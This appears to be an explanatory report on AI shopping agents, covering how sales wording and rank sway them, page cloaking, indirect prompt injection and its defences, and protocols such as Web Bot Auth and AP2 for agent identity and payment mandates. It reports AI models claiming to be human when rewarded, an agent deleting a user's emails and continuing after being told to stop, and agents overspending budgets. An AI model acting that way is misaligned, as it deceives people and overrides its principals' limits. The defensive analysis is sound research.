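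Sales figures give an agent some information about a product, but wording can persuade it without adding any. In the clearest case, GPT-4o would accept a price about 22% higher for a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for one that 1 out of 10 buyers return, though the two descriptions state the same fact. Llama-3.3-70B treated them as equal. A seller therefore has to know which model an agent uses, or write for the most common one.

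Agents can be just as easy to sway when they choose tools, which matters for WebMCP. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini a task that needed broad coverage and a choice between a tool that returned five results and one that returned ten. The model chose the five-result tool in every trial when that tool had the more polished description. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini chose the first one listed 97% of the time, while Claude Sonnet chose the second 79% of the time.

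### Newer models

Most of the shopping results come from models that companies have since replaced. A later poster from the mock-shop project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which are now about a year old themselves. It reports effects in the same directions but does not give their sizes.

In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. A product's position affected the final choice mainly at low effort. Higher effort costs companies more, so a cheap or free agent may be easier to sway than an expensive one running on the same model.

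*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested the most recent models, though on search rather than shopping. Agents answered questions about invented facts and could make only three calls to search or open documents. On the first page of results, the researchers swapped a document supporting the right answer with one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first raised the rate of wrong answers by 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase was clear for nine of the ten models.

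When the researchers instead supplied all the evidence in full, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten. This suggests that order matters largely because it affects what an agent reads before it stops looking. Opus 5's results fit that explanation well. When the wrong document came first, it never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right one. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer in 69% of such trials, so reading more doesn't prevent the error in every model.

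### Writing pages for AI systems to cite

An agent may read several reviews and buying guides before it reaches a shop, and sellers try to influence those too. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI systems that search the web will cite them or repeat their contents. Aggarwal and colleagues named it in November 2023, in a paper that marketers still quote for its claim of gains of "up to 40%".

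According to Martinez, that number comes from an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a query and had it write an answer with citations. They then edited one of the five pages, for example by adding quotations, and compared the answers. Adding quotations raised the page's share of the answer from 19.3 to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%, on a measure that gives more weight to words near the beginning. The model had already received the page, so the experiment couldn't show whether the edit would help a search engine find it, and it didn't measure visits or sales.

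The shares also had to add up to 100, so one page could gain only if others lost. When the researchers added citations to a page, the fifth-ranked page's share rose by 115% and the first-ranked page's fell by 30%. If every pushchair seller adds citations, much of the advantage disappears.

Martinez concludes from research up to July 2026 that editing a page can change how an AI system uses it once the system has retrieved it, which is much less than the GEO industry promises. None of the reviewed techniques had a stable effect, across platforms and over time, on whether systems find a page or on what people do afterwards. Some edits that attract citations make a page harder to retrieve.

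Publishing many pages may work better than improving one. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a paid promotion network across three Chinese platforms where users post their own articles. It had 1,985 accounts and an estimated 466,357 promotional placements. Between 4.5% and 20% of the retrievable pages cited by nine American and Chinese AI systems came from the network, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to it. The citations show that the systems found the network's pages, but they don't prove that the pages changed the answers. Tang and colleagues conclude that platforms need to look for coordinated accounts, because checking each article's text isn't enough.

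### Showing agents a different page

Cloaking means serving one page to software and another to people. Websites have long used it to deceive search engines. A person who clicked on a search result would still see the page meant for people, but someone who sends an agent may see only the agent's answer.

Chen and colleagues looked for cloaking on 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. They requested each page under the names of various AI programs and as an ordinary Chrome browser, keeping everything else the same. They also loaded each page in Chrome three times within a minute or two to see how much it changed on its own, since rotating headlines and advertisements can look like cloaking.

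About 5% of sites gave an altered page to a program calling itself ChatGPT-User, and 21% refused it altogether. Most of the alterations had little to do with AI, because a made-up bot with no AI company's name also got altered pages on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites included text addressed to AI systems and left it out of the pages they sent to browsers. On three of them, the text was a harmless note about documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI programs an article with a bank's sponsored copy in it, while human readers and Google's search crawler got the article without it.

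So deceptive cloaking seems to be rare, at least on the pages the researchers visited. They looked at home pages and a few pages linked from them, but skipped search results and shopping baskets, where a shop would have the most to gain by quoting an agent a different price. They also couldn't send requests from the AI companies' network addresses, so they would have missed a site that deceives only agents whose identity it can verify.

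Chen and colleagues recommend that AI services also fetch each page as an ordinary browser would, and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. A site can single out only the agents it recognises, so an agent that identifies itself truthfully is at a disadvantage.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text. The software that runs the model can mark where the page begins and ends, but the model has only learned to treat those marks as a boundary, and nothing forces it to. A well-written database program, by contrast, keeps a customer's name separate from its commands, so it never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer types.

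An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page either. The pushchair agent, for example, should follow "Enter your postcode to see delivery dates". The agent has to judge which instructions serve its principal, and an attacker tries to make it judge wrongly.

Researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that place instructions in material an agent will retrieve. The attacker needs no access to the user's conversation, only somewhere to put text, such as a web page, an email or a database record, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The site's owner may be innocent, since a stranger can leave the instructions in a comment on someone else's listing. A seller's agent can also try to manipulate a buyer's agent in conversation, as in the simulated market Magentic Marketplace.

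Companies train models to resist instructions in retrieved text, mark that text as untrusted, and use other programs to scan it for attacks. None of these defences stops every attack. Chen and colleagues found that marking text as untrusted didn't stop models from following the instructions in llms.txt files.

Other defences, such as Muse's approval requests and single-use card numbers, limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A stricter design uses one model to plan the task without ever reading the page, and another to read the page without being able to take actions. A malicious listing could then give a false price but couldn't add a purchase to the plan. This design also makes it harder for the agent to change its plan when it learns something useful, as shopping usually requires.

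Published success rates for attacks vary widely. The survey cites earlier tests in which more than 60% of attacks succeeded. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, an AI judge found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs without added defences. Newer models weren't always safer. Attacks compromised 12.6% of runs with GPT-5.4, compared with 26.3% for the earlier GPT-5 and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, a small model from the same generation as GPT-5.

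*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest test, a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates don't show that models had become safer than in other tests, because the competition counted every failed experiment by its participants and set a higher bar for success.

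Even against a model that resists 99.5% of attacks, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked. Attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant model also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

### Are people any harder to sway?

Shops have always influenced people with layout, badges and advertising, but a line of sales text can influence agents more than it influences people. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave the same pairs of products to 17 models and 30 people, sometimes adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product. These lines made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose the product, compared with 13.4 points for GPT-5 and 37.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.

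The results are less clear than the researchers' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. The added lines had less effect on nine of the 17 models than on people. Agents reacted more strongly when the products had identical prices and ratings, but the researchers didn't test people under those conditions. One of the added lines, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", is also a good reason to choose a product.

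Agents and people differed most in their response to ratings. A higher rating made agents up to 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product and people 5 points more likely, though preferring the better-rated product is reasonable. Only 30 people took part, so the effects of price, rating and order on human choices were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Other comparisons favour agents. Wadi and Ma compared their sessions with field data on human shoppers and found that agents looked at more listings and were less put off by a low rank. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites work in which agents responded less to visual and emotional advertising and more to structured, machine-readable signals. On this evidence, agents aren't simply more gullible than people, since they may respond less to a glossy photograph and more to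 a badge or a rating.

The stronger reason for concern is that so many agents share the same habits. Human shoppers vary. Some trust a familiar brand, some take the first item listed, and some distrust anything with a badge, so their mistakes benefit different sellers and partly cancel out. A million copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in favour of the same seller. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, which makes it worth spending far more to find one. The danger is realistic, since Muse alone placed about half of the agent orders that Forter counted in late November.

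Using several companies' models would help with some of these habits but not all. Models favour different positions on the page, so no single position gives a listing an advantage with all of them. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models share a preference for text written by AI, with no detectable extra preference for their own. A seller who has a listing rewritten by one company's model may therefore gain an advantage with the others too.

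One advantage of shared habits is that a company can correct them in every copy of an agent at once, which no one can do for human shoppers. But an update can also introduce new habits. Allouah and colleagues found that updates could drastically change which products agents bought.

Buyers can partly protect themselves by telling the agent what they want. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the added lines lost nearly all their effect. Agents told that the user valued such recommendations followed them almost every time and paid little attention to price or ratings. In the mock shop, an instruction to put price first reduced the influence of the "Overall Pick" badge, though the agents still favoured some positions. A buyer who asks for the cheapest pushchair that folds to 60 cm leaves the seller less room for persuasion than one who asks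 for a good pushchair.

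## How an agent shows what it is and whom it serves

When the buyer's agent opens the second-hand marketplace on Monday evening, the marketplace receives a request for a page. Its owner may want to know four things:

- whether a person or a program is using the site
- if it's a program, which company made it or runs it
- which person the program serves
- whether that person is real, and not one of a thousand accounts that a single fraudster has opened

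A site rarely needs all of these. A library can answer a catalogue search without knowing any of them. A shop that limits an offer to one per customer needs to know that its customers are different people, but not their names. A bank has to know whose money it is moving.

Whether a person or an agent is using a website can change during a visit. In Perplexity's Comet browser, the person and the assistant share a login and a shopping basket, so the assistant can fill the basket and the person can then click Pay.

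### Why the old signals fail

Since 1994, site owners have used a text file, robots.txt, to list which programs should stay away from which pages. Compliance is voluntary, as Srinivasan (2026) stresses in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*. A company can also avoid a rule against its crawler by renaming the crawler, which Anthropic and Perplexity have reportedly done.

Browsers and bots identify themselves in the user-agent string, a line of text they send with their requests. Galilee, Papper and Galloni recall in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that the term dates from a time when a user's only agent was a browser. The sender can write anything in the string. When Chen and colleagues searched for cloaking, they had their own program identify itself as ChatGPT-User. Amazon complains that Comet identifies itself as Chrome.

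A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the squares that contain a traffic light. Srinivasan notes that AI systems can now reliably solve many of the picture puzzles. Even a CAPTCHA that worked would be the wrong tool for a shop that wants to sell to agents, because it would block the pushchair buyer's agent along with the bots that test stolen cards.

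### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth replaces the unverified name with a signature. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, have been working on it since 2025. The company that runs the agent has a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Making a signature requires the private key, but anyone can use the public key to check it.

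If Meta used the system for Muse, a visit to the marketplace would work like this:

1. Meta creates a key pair and puts the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed address on a website that Meta controls.
2. Muse requests the pushchair listing. Meta's software adds the address of the directory, the time and an expiry time, and signs these together with the marketplace's domain name.
3. The marketplace, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, gets the public key from the directory or from a copy it already holds.
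4. It checks the signature. The check fails if someone used a different private key or altered any of the signed details.
5. The marketplace decides whether to admit the agent.

The signature covers the domain name, so a dishonest marketplace can't save the request and use it to pose as Muse at a bank.

A valid signature proves that someone with Meta's private key recently signed a request for this site. This is authentication, proof of who is making a request, but it identifies only the company. If a thief opened a Muse account to shop with a stolen card, the thief's requests would carry valid signatures too. The signature also doesn't show that the agent is doing what its user wants, or that it hasn't picked up a malicious instruction from another page. Because signing is voluntary, a missing signature doesn't show that the visitor is human.

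Anyone can create a key pair, so a signature from an unknown operator shows only that the visitor holds the same key as on the last visit. The system is useful only if someone keeps a list of operators worth admitting, and whoever keeps that list gains a lot of power. Srinivasan writes that OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard had all adopted the underlying signature method for agent traffic by January 2026.

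Srinivasan proposes identifying users as well, through their cryptocurrency wallets. Under a scheme called CAIP-122, the site sends the agent a random message, the agent signs it with the wallet's private key, and the site checks the signature. Coinbase's payment system, x402, combines this check with payment. The signature proves only control of a wallet, and one fraudster can own a thousand wallets, so Srinivasan's claim that x402 identifies the specific user who authorised the agent goes too far. However, a wallet can build up a good record over thousands of transactions, and its owner would lose that record by switching to a new wallet.

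### Vouching for a person without naming them

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are meant to show that a site trusts the person behind a request, without revealing who that person is. Galilee and colleagues explain that many sites already know a visitor from a login, past purchases or behaviour in an app. These sites can issue tokens that the person's agent presents to other sites. Cloudflare announced the scheme with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

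Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to vouch for someone anonymously. One method is the blind signature. The agent picks a random number and scrambles it, and a shop that knows the buyer signs the scrambled version. The agent then removes the scrambling, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The shop has never seen that number, so it can't recognise the signed number when the agent presents it as a token at the marketplace. Privacy Pass, an earlier token system, works similarly.

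A token is only as reliable as the judgement of the site that issued it. A fraudster with fifty convincing shop accounts might collect tokens from all of them, or sell them. A person who has just moved to a new country, or who rarely shops online, may have no site to vouch for them.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to adapt signed requests to shopping. Visa vets the agents and lets shops look up the agents' public keys. An agent's signature indicates whether it is there to browse or to pay, and the agent can attach details that help the shop recognise an existing customer.

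Dina (2026) reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay have joined, and that Visa has connected its payment system to ChatGPT so that agents can buy from about 175 million merchants. That is roughly the number of places that take Visa cards, so it gives little indication of how many check agents' signatures.

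### The Personal Agent Protocol

On October 6, 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents for companies, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. The protocol's website describes the present situation as "all or nothing", meaning that a company either blocks an agent or lets it sign in as the person and do anything the person could do. The protocol adds options between these two.

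A participating company publishes a file named `poppy.json` at a fixed address on its site. The file identifies the company and lists the kinds of access an agent can request, any APIs the company offers, and the company's own agent if it has one. The visiting agent starts a session as a guest, which lets it check stock or read a returns policy.

When a task involves an account, the person signs in on the company's own page and chooses what the agent may do. This uses OAuth, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons, so the agent never needs the password. Companies can also let the agent sign in with the person's password, but this gives up that advantage. The same session then covers the company's API, its web pages and any conversation with the company's agent. In a conversation, each side states whether a person or an AI is speaking.

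*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements the first draft. The agent has its own keys and signs statements about its identity and its session. Each user has a different ID at each company, so the shop and the marketplace can't link their records of the pushchair buyer by comparing IDs, though they could still do so using the delivery address. The company that runs the agent can still see both visits.

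The table compares what the four systems can establish.

| System | Is it software? | Who runs it? | Which person? | Is the person real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator declares it | Proved by signature | No | No |
| Private Access Control Tokens | No | No | Deliberately hidden | Another site vouches |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The operator declares it | Proved by signature, after vetting by Visa | The agent can supply customer details | Not directly |
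| Personal Agent Protocol | The agent declares it | Proved by signature | The account holder, after sign-in | Only as far as the company has checked the account |

The specification went from a first public draft on October 9 to version 1.0 on November 13, according to *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page of posts by its co-founder. In *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, Lane (2026) counts four drafts in a month.

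More than 100 companies had joined as design partners by mid-November, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Meta has turned the protocol on for every Muse user, and Muse now looks for a `poppy.json` file on each site it visits. Shopify publishes the file for all its shops, so shop owners don't have to do anything.

Actual use is further behind. On November 17, PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify shops and Mercury, a financial technology company. All four were still in version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use.

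Sierra named three companies as early users:

- Mercury lets agents check balances and request transfers.
- Turkish Airlines lets them look up fares and bookings, but is still working on purchases within the conversation.
- Synchrony, a lender, is only exploring what agents might do, as PyTorchKR points out.

Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, are still on the protocol's list of future work.

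### Are the rivals cooperating?

In late November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) relayed a report that competing AI companies were working together on protocols for agents. The protocols' membership lists partly support this. The logos of OpenAI and Visa appear among the Personal Agent Protocol's partners, although OpenAI's dots compete with Muse. Stripe and Shopify are members of both that protocol and Visa's. Taylor also sits on OpenAI's board.

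A company isn't obliged to build anything because its logo appears in support of a protocol, and the protocols haven't merged. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), an unofficial comparison, predicts that some of them will merge or fall out of use. It also lists a competing scheme from Decagon that launched on the same day as the Personal Agent Protocol and also deals with customers' consent. Decagon calls its scheme PACT, which is also the abbreviation for Cloudflare's unrelated tokens.

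Visa's protocol proves which agent is calling, while Sierra and Meta's is mainly a way for customers to let an agent use their accounts. Dina describes the two as rivals, but they mostly do different jobs, and a shop could sensibly use both.

### Spotting an agent that doesn't identify itself

None of these systems helps a site when an agent hides what it is. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, describes a first test, a single lookup on the bin collection site. In September, a friend in the United States asked Muse to find a collection date in Britain. Muse used the ordinary pages, although the site had an API and an MCP server, and didn't declare that it was an agent.

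*How Agents Show Up* (Loosemore, 2026) reports a larger test that followed in October. In five browser sessions, Muse presented itself as an ordinary copy of Chrome on a Linux computer, with no agent name or signature. It connected through home internet services on four different networks in Southern California, while its language and time zone were set to Britain, where Loosemore lives. Loosemore's first detection rule, which relied partly on network addresses, missed Muse altogether.

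The best clue was that Muse's browser drew pages in software, whereas every device Loosemore used by hand reported a real graphics card. A site can detect this only by running a script after the page has loaded, so it can't use the clue to decide whether to send the page.

When Loosemore instead let Muse choose how to do the lookup, it used the API every time and gave its name when the site asked for one. Loosemore calls the research "quick and dirty" because it covered one Muse account over three days. Still, it suggests that the concealment comes from how Meta set up the browser, not from a refusal by Muse to identify itself. Manic (2026) points out in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* that Muse's browsing appears as the user's own activity, and that Meta says so only in an engineering post.

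Clues like the missing graphics card are unreliable. Meta could remove this one by changing its computers or what the browser reports about them. Some people also work on remote or virtual computers that draw graphics in software, and a site that treats the clue as proof would mistake them for agents.

While agents are rare, many of the visitors that even a good detector flags would be people. Suppose a site has 10,000 visitors, of whom 200 are agents (about the share HUMAN observed in 2025) and the rest are people. A detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would flag 190 agents and 98 people. If the site turned away everyone flagged, about a third of those turned away would be people.

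Asking an agent whether it is an AI isn't reliable. Wynne tested eight leading models in *Is This a Bot?* All eight hid that they were AI when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without that instruction when the task rewarded it. An operator's signature is better evidence than a model's answer, because the operator can sign requests with software that the model doesn't control.

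### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Loosemore quotes a group of large banks whose principles call for everyone involved in a purchase to know when an AI agent is helping and on whose behalf. A marketplace that knows it is dealing with an agent can direct it to an API, ask the buyer to confirm an expensive order and keep a record in case of a dispute. Disclosure would also save money that companies now spend on detecting agents and avoiding detection. Loosemore expects consumers to lose whichever side wins that contest.

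One objection is that sites will block agents that identify themselves honestly. In Chen and colleagues' test, about a fifth of the sites refused a visitor posing as ChatGPT-User. Some may have detected the impersonation, but refusals are common enough to explain why a company might prefer its agent to look like Chrome.

There is less evidence that agents get worse prices. A shop might charge an agent more if it expected the agent to accept the first offer, or less if it expected the agent to compare ten shops. *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) warns of price discrimination by a party that sees people's sessions across many businesses, rather than by a single shop. The company that runs the agent sees those sessions whether or not the agent identifies itself to shops.

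Anonymity is a stronger objection, though mainly to naming the person the agent acts for. People can look at pushchairs in a shop without giving their names, and they should be able to do the same when they send an agent. An agent that says it is software reveals very little about its user. The banks' principle also covers the user's identity, which makes sense for a payment, where a bank already has to know its customer, but not for a search.

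Even a signature that names only the operator can identify a person if the operator has just one user. Someone who runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a home computer would have their own key, and every site that checked it could recognise them. A Muse user would share Meta's signature with all other Muse users. The system thus gives more privacy to a large company's customers than to people who run their own agents, many of whom do so for privacy.

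Small developers can easily create a key, but persuading thousands of sites to trust it is hard. Srinivasan, who supports verified identity, warns that a few identity providers could form a cartel, and recommends simple registration and exemptions for small developers. Neely advises businesses to ask whether an agent without certification could still reach them. Cloudflare responds that its tools use open standards and that site owners can choose other suppliers. The standards are open, but Cloudflare already handles so much of the web's traffic that it has a large say in which signatures are accepted.

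A legal duty to disclose would bind Meta and OpenAI but do little to stop thieves, who already break the law. It would still be useful where an agent logs in, negotiates or buys, because the other side may rely on what the agent does. The benefit is too small to justify making every hobbyist register just to read public pages. The law could require disclosure that a visitor is software without requiring the user's name.

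Companies can also reward agents for identifying themselves. Loosemore made missed-bin reports available only through the API for this reason, without knowing whether it would work. The Personal Agent Protocol similarly offers faster and more reliable access to agents that identify themselves, but on a much larger scale. If shops use the information mainly to turn agents away, Meta will have good reason to send Muse back to the ordinary pages.

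## How a person gives an agent authority and limits it

Authentication, the subject of the last section, establishes only that a request came from Muse and whose account Muse is using. The marketplace still doesn't know what the buyer asked Muse to do. Authorisation is proof that whoever makes a request has permission to make it. Fidelity is how closely an agent's actions match what its principal wanted. Authorisation doesn't guarantee fidelity, because an agent with a valid signature and permission to spend $150 can still buy a pushchair that the buyer can't use.

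Software can check a signature or a spending limit. It can't fully check fidelity, because buyers never write down everything they want.

### Passwords and scoped tokens

The simplest way to give an agent authority is to give it a password. On the marketplace, the agent could then search and pay, but it could also read old messages, change the delivery address and close the account. The marketplace couldn't tell which of these actions the buyer had agreed to, and the buyer could withdraw permission only by changing the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials. The login gives the agent access to every record, including a specialist's video that it can't process, and the agent suggests a diagnosis without using the video.

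Giving the agent a card number and telling it to keep to a budget is also risky, because a prompt can't enforce the budget. Text on a malicious page may lead the agent to ignore it, and agents in trading experiments have exceeded their budgets with no attacker involved. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting the researcher's emails anyway and continued when told to stop.

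A scoped token gives an agent less access than a password does. Under OAuth, the sign-in standard that the Personal Agent Protocol uses, a site issues a token that the agent presents instead of a password. The token lists the agent's permissions, called scopes, and the site refuses any request outside them. A marketplace token might let a buyer's agent read listings and message sellers until Friday, but not change the buyer's address. The buyer can cancel the token without changing the password.

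A broad scope can still give an agent too much authority. Permission to "write" could cover sending a message, spending money and deleting a file. Yan had three people label 120 tools by what each could do, then tried to derive the same labels from broad read, write and administrator scopes. The two sets of labels matched exactly for only 16.7% of the tools.

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth so that a site can check the person, the agent and the permission separately:

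1. The buyer signs in with an identity provider, which issues an ID token for the buyer.
2. The buyer registers the agent with the provider. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. The buyer signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It can list what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a site can find out whether the buyer has cancelled it.
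4. The marketplace checks all three tokens before it grants access.

Ordinary software can reliably limit which accounts, files and sites an agent uses, because someone can list them. A task such as "buy a used pushchair" is harder to turn into a list. South and colleagues suggest that the person describe the limits in ordinary language, then approve a model's translation of them into formal rules. The model then has no part in enforcing the rules, but the person has to notice any mistake in the translation.

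*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems to see whether they require little effort from the user, define rules formally and enforce them without depending on AI. No system fully achieved all three.

### Who signs what in AP2

A mandate is a signed record of what a principal has allowed an agent to do and the limits on that permission. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to use mandates in online payments. According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on the specification now continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for sign-in standards.

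The current version of AP2, 0.2, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how much it pays and to whom. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to arrange, while a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. Older descriptions of AP2 refer to Cart, Intent and Payment Mandates.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider and a "trusted surface". The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The trusted surface is a screen where the buyer reads and approves a mandate. It must run on ordinary code without a language model, because AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treat every agent as a possible attacker.

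If the buyer is present at the end, the process resembles an ordinary checkout. The merchant signs a statement of the basket's contents and price, and the buyer approves closed mandates for it. If the buyer wants to leave the agent to it, the signatures come in this order:

| When | Document | Who signs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the buyer leaves | Open Checkout Mandate | Buyer | Merchant |
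| Before the buyer leaves | Open Payment Mandate | Buyer | Credential provider and payment processor |
| When the agent has filled a basket | Contents and price | Merchant | Merchant, against the Checkout Mandate |
| Before payment | Closed Checkout Mandate | Agent | Merchant |
| Before payment | Closed Payment Mandate | Agent | Credential provider and payment processor |
| After payment | Payment and checkout receipts | Payment processor and merchant | Anyone settling a dispute |

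Each closed mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed basket. The hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the basket, so the merchant can't raise the price after the agent has signed. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief can't use one without the agent's private key.

AP2 lets the company that runs the agent sign with its own key, instead of the buyer signing with theirs, after the company's trusted surface has obtained the buyer's consent. This is simpler, but the proof that the buyer agreed then depends on a company that may itself be to blame for a bad purchase.

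AP2 also doesn't fully protect against an agent that uses the same mandate twice. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* forbids the agent to sign overlapping purchases and suggests enforcing this with ordinary code, but credential providers and payment processors don't have to reject a second purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds a check to make each mandate usable only once. The current specification also doesn't cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

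### What the other protocols allow

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank can take the money back from the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale. The merchant can contest this with evidence that the customer agreed. The table compares how AP2 and three other protocols fit into this arrangement.

| Protocol | What it lets an agent do | Who bears a disputed charge |
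|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Prove what the buyer authorised | AP2 doesn't decide, but the mandates are evidence |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Find products and, in its original use, buy them inside ChatGPT | The merchant of record in the first instance, which is the shop |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Search a shop's catalogue, use loyalty benefits and check out | The payment method's rules decide, with AP2 mandates as optional evidence |
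| x402 | Pay for a digital service as part of a web request | Usually the payer, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

OpenAI and Stripe introduced ACP in 2025. Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation reports that OpenAI narrowed its use in March 2026 to finding products, which left merchants more room to run their own checkouts. UCP, which Google and Shopify developed with several large retailers, covers more of the shopping process. The August 2026 version of UCP includes AP2 mandates as an optional extension.

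Coinbase's x402 suits purchases too small for a card, such as a fraction of a cent for a piece of data. A service answers the agent's request with a demand for payment, and the agent pays in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to the value of an ordinary currency. The payment doesn't pass through a card network, so no bank can reverse it. An agent can combine x402 with AP2 to give the buyer a record of the agreement, but there would still be no one who could order a refund.

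Signed mandates may help merchants more than buyers. In a dispute, a shop that can produce a buyer's signed limits has a better case than one that can show only that someone used the card. Mandates don't settle who is legally liable, and protocols can have faults. Jones cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities across three agentic commerce platforms. Attackers could exploit some of these vulnerabilities whichever model the agent used.

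Most agents still pay without a commerce protocol, as Forter's order counts show. On an ordinary checkout page, the practical safeguard is a restricted payment credential, such as Muse's single-use card number. Jones writes that Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express have each built their own version, and that no open standard works across networks. A spending cap on a card limits how much an agent can spend, but it doesn't restrict what the agent buys.

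### The pushchair errand with a mandate

Suppose that the shop and the marketplace both support AP2. The buyer wants a used pushchair for at most $150, delivered by Friday, December 11. AP2's standard limits identify goods by item number and have no field for "any used pushchair". On Monday evening the agent therefore finds three candidates before it asks the buyer to approve these open mandates:

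```
Checkout Mandate
  merchants:  the shop, the marketplace
  buy one of: "Refurbished pushchair"
              "Pushchair, good condition"
              "Lightweight pushchair, used"

Payment Mandate
  amount:     at most 150.00 USD
  payees:     the shop, the marketplace
  pay by:     2026-12-11
```

The agent can then try to buy any of the three:

| Purchase | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The private seller's pushchair, if the seller accepts $145 including delivery | $145 | Permitted |
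| The shop's refurbished pushchair, at $140 plus $20 delivery | $160 | Refused |
| The shop's lightweight pushchair, at $90 plus $15 delivery | $105 | Passes every check, but the buyer has a newborn and the seat doesn't lie flat |

The credential provider refuses the payment for the refurbished pushchair because the $150 limit applies to the whole payment, including delivery, which may not be what the buyer meant. The limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider and the payment processor, so the shop doesn't need to see it. A shop that processes its own payments could see the limit, but only after agreeing a price.

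The mandate has no standard field for the delivery date either. "Pay by" sets a deadline only for the agent's payment, so a pushchair bought on Thursday could arrive the following week without breaking any limit. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, but these work only if the businesses that check the mandate support them.

In the lightweight pushchair example, the item is on the approved list, the price is well under the limit and every signature is valid. Nobody has cheated and nothing has malfunctioned. But the list only has to include an item number and a title, so the buyer may have approved "Lightweight pushchair, used" without learning anything about the seat. If the buyer complains, the signed record supports the shop.

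### Why instructions are always incomplete

The buyer could have added "suitable for a newborn", but the pushchair might also be too wide for the front door, smell of smoke or have a faulty brake. Trying to list every such condition in advance would take longer than doing the shopping. People leave conditions out because they take them for granted, or because they don't realise a condition matters until they see a particular pushchair. In the 2001 story about the semantic web, Pete objected to the clinic only when he saw that it was across town.

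Strict limits also rule out purchases the buyer would welcome. Most people with a $150 limit would want to hear about an almost new pushchair for $152.

Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the key question in delegated payments is whether each important step stayed inside the principal's mandate. That is a good test for theft and overspending, but the purchase of the lightweight pushchair passes it. AP2 requires an agent to repeat back what it thinks the buyer wants before it acts alone. This can reveal a misunderstanding, but is less likely to reveal something the buyer never mentioned.

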